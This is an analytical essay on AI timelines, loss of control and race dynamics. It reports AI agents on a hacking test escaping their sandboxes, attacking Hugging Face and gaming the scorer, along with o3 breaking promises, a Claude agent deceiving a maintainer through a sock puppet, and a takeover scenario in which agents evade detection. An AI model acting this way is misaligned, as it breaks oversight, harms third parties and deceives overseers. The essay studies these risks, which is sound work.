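A model's ability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the quality of the methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimated that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

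Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the speed of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' speed. Making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computers would then require researchers to work about 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises her guess to about 10 times because the easy ideas are running out.

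Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as fast, which fits surprisingly well. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved enormously since then, but it isn't clear that people have become better at judging its effect on their speed.

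In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that making researchers about 5 times as fast would double overall progress. Anthropic had said doubling would take roughly ten times the benefit it was then seeing, which Redwood takes to mean a speed-up of about 40 times. Anthropic has probably reached the required speed-up if it is 5 times, but even a 12-fold speed-up is well short if the requirement is 40.

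A better way to measure the benefit is to assign AI models to people at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result, but the two models came out only about four months apart.

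### What could slow it down

Computing power is the most obvious limit, because faster researchers don't help much if they are all waiting for the same computers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and had reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Three more years of that growth would take it above $2.5 trillion a year. The growth will slow unless AI earns enough to cover that spending. The chips would also have to come largely from factories in Taiwan.

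Judgement could be another limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. If AI did 90% of all this work instantly but humans still had to choose the experiments, and that choosing made up the other 10%, development could be at most ten times as fast. That would still be a huge acceleration, so a bottleneck like this would limit the explosion without preventing it.

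*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis is the part of the assessment most relevant to Harari's deadline.

### How the forecasts have moved

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave an even chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. But when the 2023 respondents were asked about every *occupation*, they gave a date of 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests they had no settled view of what they were predicting. These surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents hadn't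 seen anything like the models of 2026.

In 2020, Cotra thought AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would most likely arrive around 2050. Two years later, she moved her estimate to about 2040. In her November 2026 essay, she writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. She makes this conditional on the acceleration compounding and does not predict that it will. She adds that the findings point to earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of very rapid progress.

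Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on its own research. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that AI might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that a very steep rise, seen in only six months of data, will continue. It also assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI already does. The results from Epoch and METR give some reason to doubt this second assumption.

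At the other end, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2025 that AI would take decades to transform the economy, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They could be right even if the technology arrives early. The failed predictions that Huang listed were also mostly about adoption. But forecasters have recently tended to underestimate how quickly AI's capabilities would improve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra recalls guessing that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Forty hours is about a working week, though METR's measurement used a different set of tasks.

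Some people in the industry think artificial general intelligence is already here. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said so when GPT-6 Astra came out, according to Latent Space. Harari's view has also shifted, though less than his critics might expect. In 2023 he told a London audience that if the AI of the time was an amoeba, it could become a T. rex "within 10 or 20 years", as Fortune (2023) reported. The early end of that range, 2033, is before the limit he gave in Taiwan.

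### Results that would settle it

For desk work, the most useful result would be for a model to meet the employee standard on most of the tasks in a repeat of Epoch's test, without a person picking out its best attempts. Similar results from law firms, banks and ministries would show that AI had surpassed people at much of the work Harari is worried about. On present trends, this looks more likely than not to happen well before 2036. The case for this forecast would be much weaker if models could finish year-long software projects in 2029 but still couldn't design a test that METR's staff wanted to use.

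It is much less certain when AI will be better than humans at everything. That would require robots that can do skilled manual work in places they have never seen, and the evidence on software and mathematics is little help in predicting when those will arrive. But AI that did research better than people could work on the robots too, so the timing depends heavily on whether self-improvement continues. One way to find out is to see whether a leading company's models keep improving at the new pace after its spending on computing power starts growing more slowly. If they do, AI labour is making up for the slower growth in computing power, and Harari's ten years may be far too long.

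## Whether people could lose control of AI

People could lose control of AI in two ways. AI systems could pursue aims their makers never intended and evade attempts to correct them, or people could hand decisions to AI, usually for sensible reasons, until they can't take them back. Harari's warning covers both, but a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent the other.

### How AI could come to resist correction

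An AI model's resistance to human control would begin in training. Developers can't write an aim directly into a modern model. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, which may produce a model that does what they wanted or one that has learned something else that earns the same scores. If their tests miss the difference, the company gives the model real work and access to computers, money or other AI systems. When somebody eventually tries to correct the model, it hides what it is doing or misleads them, because a correction would stop it from finishing. For people to lose control, the model would also have to be capable enough to defeat their attempts to correct it.

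An AI could behave like this without fearing death, because an agent whose goal is to buy as much tin as possible will buy less if someone turns it off.

People could break this chain with better scoring, better tests, isolated computers, monitoring and a reliable way to shut systems down. If each of these five safeguards stopped 90% of dangerous systems and they failed independently, only one dangerous system in 100,000 would get past all five. But if the systems that got past one safeguard did so with an ability that defeats all five, such as skilled deception, one in ten would get through. Most of the disagreement about resistance is over which case is closer to the truth.

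### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the safeguards that its customers' models have.

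Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server, and then found a way onto the internet.

Two METR employees and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files sent in under a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had also read the test's published description and concluded that the scorer would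 check how they got the answer. Hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to find clues about how the scorer worked. They got into dozens of its servers. OpenAI later explained that its own version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the others' behaviour was "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading soon joined it. One had paused because it recognised that the action was unauthorised, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the post as permission.

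Other agents wrecked their own attempts at the test so that the rest could learn from the results. This fits badly with Harari's idea of a will to survive, because the agents did a lot of damage while showing little interest in their own survival.

#### Who noticed

Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own systems with software that uses AI to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, described an attack by autonomous agents, but the company didn't yet know whose they were. It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. It had closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to the authorities.

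OpenAI's security system raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff connected the alert to the break-in the next day. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity.

According to the less flattering August account, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people who dealt with it didn't realise what the agents had been doing. They accidentally wiped the message board while repairing the server, and agents in the next round of tests set up another within days. OpenAI therefore had about six weeks' warning, but it didn't reach the people who needed it.

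OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't been running its usual monitor of the models' reasoning on these tests. It believes its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, giving the model the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results suggest that fairly ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal, although OpenAI already knew what to look for when it produced the results.

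#### What the incident is evidence of

TIME reported that observers saw the attack as the first real loss-of-control scenario, though its immediate consequences were limited (Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). For at least eleven days, nobody at OpenAI was directing these agents. Once staff understood the problem, they stopped the runs and locked the main model away, which they would be unable to do in a lasting loss of control.

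The incident shows a large group of agents pursuing an aim nobody gave them and cooperating across barriers meant to separate them, but it is weaker evidence that AI will deceive people. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, but the investigators saw only small, obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, although a person reading the same records would also have been misled.

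The investigators almost exclusively studied 7 to 13 July. They had agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The independent investigation did not cover this incident, which is probably the most relevant to a takeover because it happened inside a company that builds AI.

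Cotra, one of the investigators, was alarmed by what she found. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compares the July attack with the cheating known six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or looked up its answers. She feels that the attack is more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover.

She imagines agents setting up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers, which she thinks they will probably be able to do by about the end of February 2027. In her scenario, the agents then recruit newer models and weaken the systems that might detect them. The company keeps handing work to AI until the hidden group effectively runs it. By then, governments and armies may also depend on the company's models, so the group could seize power by force.

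"Halfway" is hard to make sense of because the remaining steps are of a different kind. The July agents cooperated for a few days to cheat on a test, and they left more than a million entries on a server. A hidden operation would have to stay secret for months and recruit models that didn't exist when it began. Cotra replies that the July agents weren't trying to be stealthy, and that a group that did try might not give such a clear warning. She's right, but that also means we can learn little from the incident about how well agents could hide from people.

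### Working for the grade

The July agents' focus on the scorer may come from the way companies train AI. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether training teaches models to please whatever grades them. They call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to test for because a model that aims to help its user and one that aims for a high grade behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping.

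The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one harmless style of computer code and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated:

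*grader gap = share of answers in style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B, minus the share in style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A*

For example, if the first copy uses style A in 70% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. The comparison matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might answer as if users shared it.

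The researchers used this method to test versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. The researchers found no similar increase when they set users against OpenAI's leadership, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

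| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version already broke its promise in nearly 87% of cases before it read any of the documents. The documents about finishing the task therefore hardly changed its behaviour, while the ones about honesty changed it a great deal. An optimistic reading is that developers who reward honesty will mostly get it. Højmark and colleagues worry that the model will be honest only while it thinks it is being graded.

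The method seems to work. On short programming tasks, the largest gap pointed to the party that the researchers had trained the models to please. A model that Redwood had trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

But the o3 results come from one older model, mostly on coding tasks, and customers never used these versions. Safety training might remove the tendency, or it might only teach the model which answers safety graders like. The two outcomes would look the same in most tests. A mistaken aim could therefore survive testing, and the rest of the chain depends on that step.

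Models also increasingly suspect they are being tested, which makes test results harder to interpret. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

### Decisions people can't take back

People could hand over control to AI even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little, without any sudden leap in AI's abilities, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe.

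The argument is that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so they have to keep those people reasonably content. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them with AI, so people can be replaced even if no one wants that to happen. As people matter less to the economy, they find it harder to influence politics, which makes their economic losses harder to reverse.

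Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on ten million workers. A general strike would cost it a fortune, so it negotiates. Thirty years later, it gets 90% of its revenue from six companies that run AI, and a strike costs it almost nothing. Everyone can still vote, but the companies can threaten to move abroad, AI writes most of what voters read, and the civil servants who would have to carry out a reform the companies opposed are AI systems that the companies supply.

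*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version of the same chain, in which people lose their jobs to AI and then can't afford what they need to survive. In that version, much of the protection has to come late, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

People could also act earlier. A bank could let human officers decide a randomly chosen tenth of its loans, which would keep them in practice and show whether the AI was still better. But the bank would lose a little money and its rivals would not, so a regulator would probably have to require this of every bank. A country that required it would be at the same disadvantage against foreign competitors.

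#### The difference from Harari's account

Harari also expects AI to take over quietly through institutions, because it is better than people at words and paperwork. He worries mainly that people will stop understanding the systems they depend on, like the cows in his story about finance. Kulveit and colleagues worry more that the systems will stop needing people. One problem can occur without the other. For example, a population of brilliant economists could understand the six companies perfectly and still have no way to influence them.

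Harari's proposed ban on legal personhood would stop an AI from owning a company, but it wouldn't stop human owners from replacing their staff with AI. Harari thinks democracies are safer because their power is spread among many institutions. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, those institutions could weaken together, since they all relied on the same people being useful.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is an obvious weak point in the argument, because tens of millions of people who lost their jobs would protest. They would still have votes for years, and probably a lot of sympathy. A slow disaster, unlike a sudden one, gives people time to respond. But they have to notice when responding is becoming too difficult, and each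 step may look like an improvement.

There is less evidence for handover than for resistance, because nobody can run an experiment on a whole society. The Hugging Face incident offers a small example of handover. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis. They had to defer to the AI substantially, and it made errors that they didn't catch for some time. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

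Using AI was sensible, because they could not have done a similar investigation without it in the time they had. They also checked what they could and published their doubts, so they were still in charge of the work. But if people need AI to find out what AI has done, they have already handed over part of its supervision. Handover of this kind can make it easier for AI to resist human control, and Cotra's takeover story depends on that.

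### Three years or ordinary faults

The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. He helped invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

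Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance was around 10% for the next year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Only the first estimate assumes that nobody slows down, and Christiano said the one-year risk would be significantly above 10% in that case.

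He told Patel there was roughly a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if development doesn't slow. He expects AI to speed up its own development so quickly that people can't keep control of what it produces. A company that tried to wait might not be able to, because its security is too weak to stop someone from stealing the system. He thinks no current method gives people a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence.

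His evidence from existing systems is about cheating. In Toronto he described a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to complete a challenge. When a maintainer of the software stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done and invented another user to argue on its behalf. Unlike most of the agents in July, this one deceived a human.

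Christiano had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His warning is therefore more informative than one from somebody who has predicted disaster for twenty years. His percentages are still personal judgements that no one can calculate from the July attack or any other experiment.

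Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said of the agent in the Hugging Face attack, "It's not gone rogue" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). In his view, the agent did what someone had asked it to do, and cheated. This fits well with Jensen Huang's advice to find the root cause of each accident. The causes OpenAI listed do seem like engineering problems: impossible tasks, a faulty sandbox and a monitor that wasn't running.

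Woodward was speaking the day after OpenAI's first statement, before outsiders knew about the 1,200 agents. The agents also went beyond what they had been asked to do, because their instructions told them to use only one particular flaw. But he's right that none of this required malice, and Christiano's argument doesn't depend on it. Cheating because it earned high scores is an ordinary fault in a model, but it could also be how a takeover starts if the model is capable enough.

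The two sides could agree about everything that happened in July and still disagree about what comes next. In most engineering, faults become rarer and milder as people repair them. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software resembles this. In the o3 experiment, however, reward-seeking grew with more training. When OpenAI looked back at a training run behind the model that led the July attack, it found that severe unauthorised communication between agents had also become more common as training went on.

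Another attack like July's, with all the normal safeguards switched on, should make anyone who sees only ordinary faults much more worried. An agent that hid from people for weeks, or kept a copy of itself running after a shutdown, would be even stronger evidence of something beyond ordinary faults. It would mean that people had fixed the known causes and the problem had become too serious for those fixes to solve.

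Christiano's side should be reassured if researchers repeated the o3 experiment on the strongest finished models and found almost no grader gap, even after much more training. That would be better evidence than a good score on an ordinary safety test, because the method changes a model's beliefs beforehand and doesn't depend on the test fooling the model. Outside investigators would need to run the experiment, with access to the models companies use internally.

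Three years without a takeover would be only weak evidence that the risk had been low. Suppose someone considers Christiano's 50% estimate and a 1% estimate equally likely to be right, and development continues at full speed until the end of 2029 without disaster. That outcome had a 50% chance under Christiano's estimate and a 99% chance under the other, so that person should still give Christiano's estimate about one chance in three of having been right.

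## Whether anyone is slowing down, and whether rivals could do it together

Christiano's coin-flip estimate assumes that companies keep developing AI as fast as possible. Harari's claim in Taiwan that nobody is slowing the race suggests that they are. Companies and governments did hold back several models in 2026, but they mostly delayed customers' access, which does little to delay the development of the next model.

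### Delayed releases

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own software first. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them. So Anthropic had a decent reason to hold back, but the restraint lasted about two months. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

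Three days after that launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare covers both cases in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), though officially there is no licensing. Trump's executive order that June called for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government examine top models for up to 30 days before release. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what officials check for.

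Taking models off the market can be consistent with the administration's keenness to win the race. It can want American companies to build the strongest AI and still want a say in who gets to use it.

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and starts selling it on 1 June. If its engineers use the model from March onwards to write code and run experiments, the wait doesn't delay its successor, even though the public sees nothing new for three months. Suppose another company starts selling its model on 1 March but doesn't use it to build anything until June. That company has slowed its development without delaying a release.

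Anthropic seems to have kept working. METR found that Anthropic's models improved twice as fast during a period that included both the Mythos restriction and the government's withdrawal order.

A two-month delay still gives a bank time to fix many of the flaws that a new model could exploit. A delay might also slow development slightly, because the company has less revenue to spend on chips and its rivals can't copy the model yet. But 19 days of lost sales won't hold back a company whose spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year.

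### After the calls to slow down

After Demis Hassabis welcomed Amodei's call for pacing, Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, though the heads of both companies had said they wanted to pace frontier AI development.

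Counting releases can exaggerate how fast the race is moving, and counting delays can exaggerate how much companies are holding back. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Neon only third overall. Its main attraction was that it did coding work about as well as some leading models at roughly half the cost per task, which helps customers but doesn't advance what the best models can do.

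Google advanced the frontier of AI capability with Gemini 4 Carbon while restricting the model's release. On 28 October, when only selected users could try it, the model took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, nine points above Google's previous model.

The nearest thing to slower development is the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic plans to try. If a company builds a new generation every six months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 8%. Amodei proposed such waits at the end of November, so the proposal doesn't count against what Harari said in October.

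So Harari was wrong about releases but, as far as outsiders can tell, right about development. No leading company had shown that it was building AI more slowly than it could.

### Why rivals race

In this example, two rivals, A and B, each have to decide whether to slow down or race. They could be companies or countries. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for them.

| | B slows | B races |
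| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

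With these payoffs, A would race even if it were certain that B would slow down, because it would get 4 points instead of 3. Each rival gains one extra point by racing, whether or not it trusts the other. This is a problem for Harari, who thinks distrust keeps the race going.

But racing alone is worth 4 only if the winner can control what it has built. Suppose the danger of losing control cuts that value from 4 to 2 and the other numbers stay the same. A's best choice then depends on what it expects B to do. If B slows, A prefers to slow as well, because 3 is more than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, because 1 is more than 0.

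Let *p* be the chance, in A's view, that B will slow down. If A slows, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which averages 3*p*. If A races, it gets 2 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, which averages 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Slowing is better when

3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *p* > 1/2. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will slow, slowing is worth 1.2 on average and racing 1.4, so A races. At 70%, slowing is worth 2.1 and racing 1.7, so A slows.

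This makes Harari's point about trust precise. Two rivals can agree about the danger and both want to slow down, but still race because each thinks the other probably won't slow down. If each became more confident that the other would, they could both slow down even if their interests stayed the same. This also explains how the developers Harari talks to could distrust both their competitors and the AI and still keep building it.

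"Trust" in this sense is only an estimate of what the other side will do, so it doesn't require affection or shared values. An American official who thinks the Chinese government is wicked could still put *p* at 90% if inspectors had just counted its chips.

#### How much danger it takes

Much of the argument between Harari and people who want to press on is about how likely the winner of the race is to lose control of its AI. Suppose winning is worth 4 if the winner keeps control and 0 if it doesn't, while slowing down together is worth 3 to each rival. Christiano's estimate of the chance of losing control in a race at full speed is about 50%, which makes racing alone worth about 2. At Hubinger's 10%, racing alone is worth 3.6, so the rivals are back in the prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth more than slowing down together only if the chance of losing control is below 25%.

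That calculation treats losing control of AI as no worse than losing to a rival, which hardly anyone who worries about extinction would accept. If losing control is scored at −10, a 10% chance of it reduces the value of racing against a rival that slows down to 2.6, and slowing is better as long as the rival slows too. So people can agree about the odds but disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad it would be to come second. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins makes most sense if coming second is close to the worst possible outcome.

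#### What the example leaves out

There are more than two racers. Suppose a company has five rivals, and any one of them can spoil the slowdown for everyone by continuing to race. Before slowing down itself, the company needs to think it more likely than not that all five will slow. If their decisions are independent, each must have about an 87% chance of slowing, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about a half. This is a good reason for companies to want a government to impose the same rule on all of them at once.

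The example also has each side choose only once, whereas real companies and countries can watch each other and respond. Suppose the original payoffs apply, but A and B choose again every month, and B slows until A cheats, after which B always races. Over two months, A gets 4 + 1 = 5 by cheating at once and 3 + 3 = 6 by slowing throughout. The threat of retaliation can therefore keep even selfish rivals to a deal, but only if B notices the cheating and a one-month lead isn't enough to win for good. A fast enough burst of recursive self-improvement would make a one-month lead enough.

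A country that slows down alone is still in danger, because everybody suffers if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The 0 in the table is therefore probably too high. The table also leaves out people in places like Taipei and Nairobi, who would bear the consequences of a race between Washington and Beijing without having chosen it.

### How much caution a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by researchers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of *capability* and chooses a level of *safety* anywhere from 0 to 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance that it causes a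 catastrophe for everyone.

The model also includes *enmity*, which measures how much a team hates losing. At 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe. At 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know how capable the others are. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful, the team behind can skip some precautions and overtake it. Overtaking is worth the extra danger only if the team behind minds losing enough. The leader's best choice works out as

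*safety = lead ÷ enmity*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and there is a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. The risk falls because the team behind has less reason to take a desperate gamble, even though no team has become more capable or signed an agreement.

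This is close to Amodei's reasoning that the democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. It also supports Harari's interest in reducing hostility, which can sound vague as he describes it, because halving the enmity in the model does as much good as doubling the lead.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that extra teams can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More teams usually means a closer race. If each team's capability is random, with every level in a range equally likely, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

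Their strangest finding is that information increases the danger, which is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability and highest when they all know everyone's. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how many precautions to drop to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close can't add precautions without risking its lead.

Inspections can still help, because learning whether a rival is keeping a promise is different from learning how strong it is. The teams in the model can't make agreements, so they have no promises to check. In the two-player example, evidence that the other side is keeping its word raises *p* and makes slowing more attractive. Inspectors should therefore report whether a laboratory is within the agreed limits and say as little as possible about how good its models are. Companies now do nearly the opposite, publishing benchmark scores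 within hours of a release.

The model is very simple. It assumes that there is a single winner and that safety always slows development. Real customers may prefer a safer product, which would reward a company for being careful. But an AI used only inside the company that built it has no customers to provide that incentive, and most of the worry about recursive self-improvement concerns AI of that kind.

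### What inspectors could check

Verification means one party checking that another is keeping an agreement. It is easiest with large physical objects, and frontier AI needs some very large ones.

A training run is the long computation through which a model learns. Suppose one takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days each chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so the developer needs roughly 320,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site draws about 450 megawatts, enough for well over 300,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and the power company knows who pays for the electricity.

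Inspectors could also count the chips as they leave the factory. This is more realistic than for most products because a few plants, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all the most advanced chips. But a count wouldn't show what the chips were being used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the computation and check whether the results matched the snapshots, which they wouldn't if the developer had secretly trained something else.

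The engineering is difficult but probably not hopeless. The bigger problem is what such a system would miss.

Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that needed 320,000 chips would need about 36,000 two years later, and a limit that at first covered every frontier model would later miss new models that are just as capable. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

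Large training runs are also only part of AI development. Companies improve models through reinforcement learning, and they use thousands of AI agents to do research. They could use the same data centre to answer customers' questions one day and run those agents the next, and the two uses would look the same from outside.

A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The inclusion of overseas data centres suggests that counting the chips inside China is not enough.

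The same restrictions may make future verification harder by pushing China to make its own chips, which only China could count. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, inspectors could rely on factory records from Taiwan for some time.

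Amodei proposes putting inspectors inside American companies' laboratories, where they could catch some of what chip counts miss. But neither superpower is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into the laboratories that hold its most valuable secrets. Inspectors could also overlook things, since even OpenAI's own staff failed for about six weeks to notice what their agents were doing before the attack on Hugging Face.

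Verification doesn't need to be perfect, however. In the two-player example, each side only needs to think the other is more likely than not to comply. A system that caught large violations within a month or two might be enough, provided neither side could win the race through smaller ones.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while they hated and feared each other, which suggests that the United States and China could reach a deal without first becoming friends. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Later treaties added on-site inspections. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each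 have up to 1,550 deployed warheads and inspect the other up to 18 times a year.

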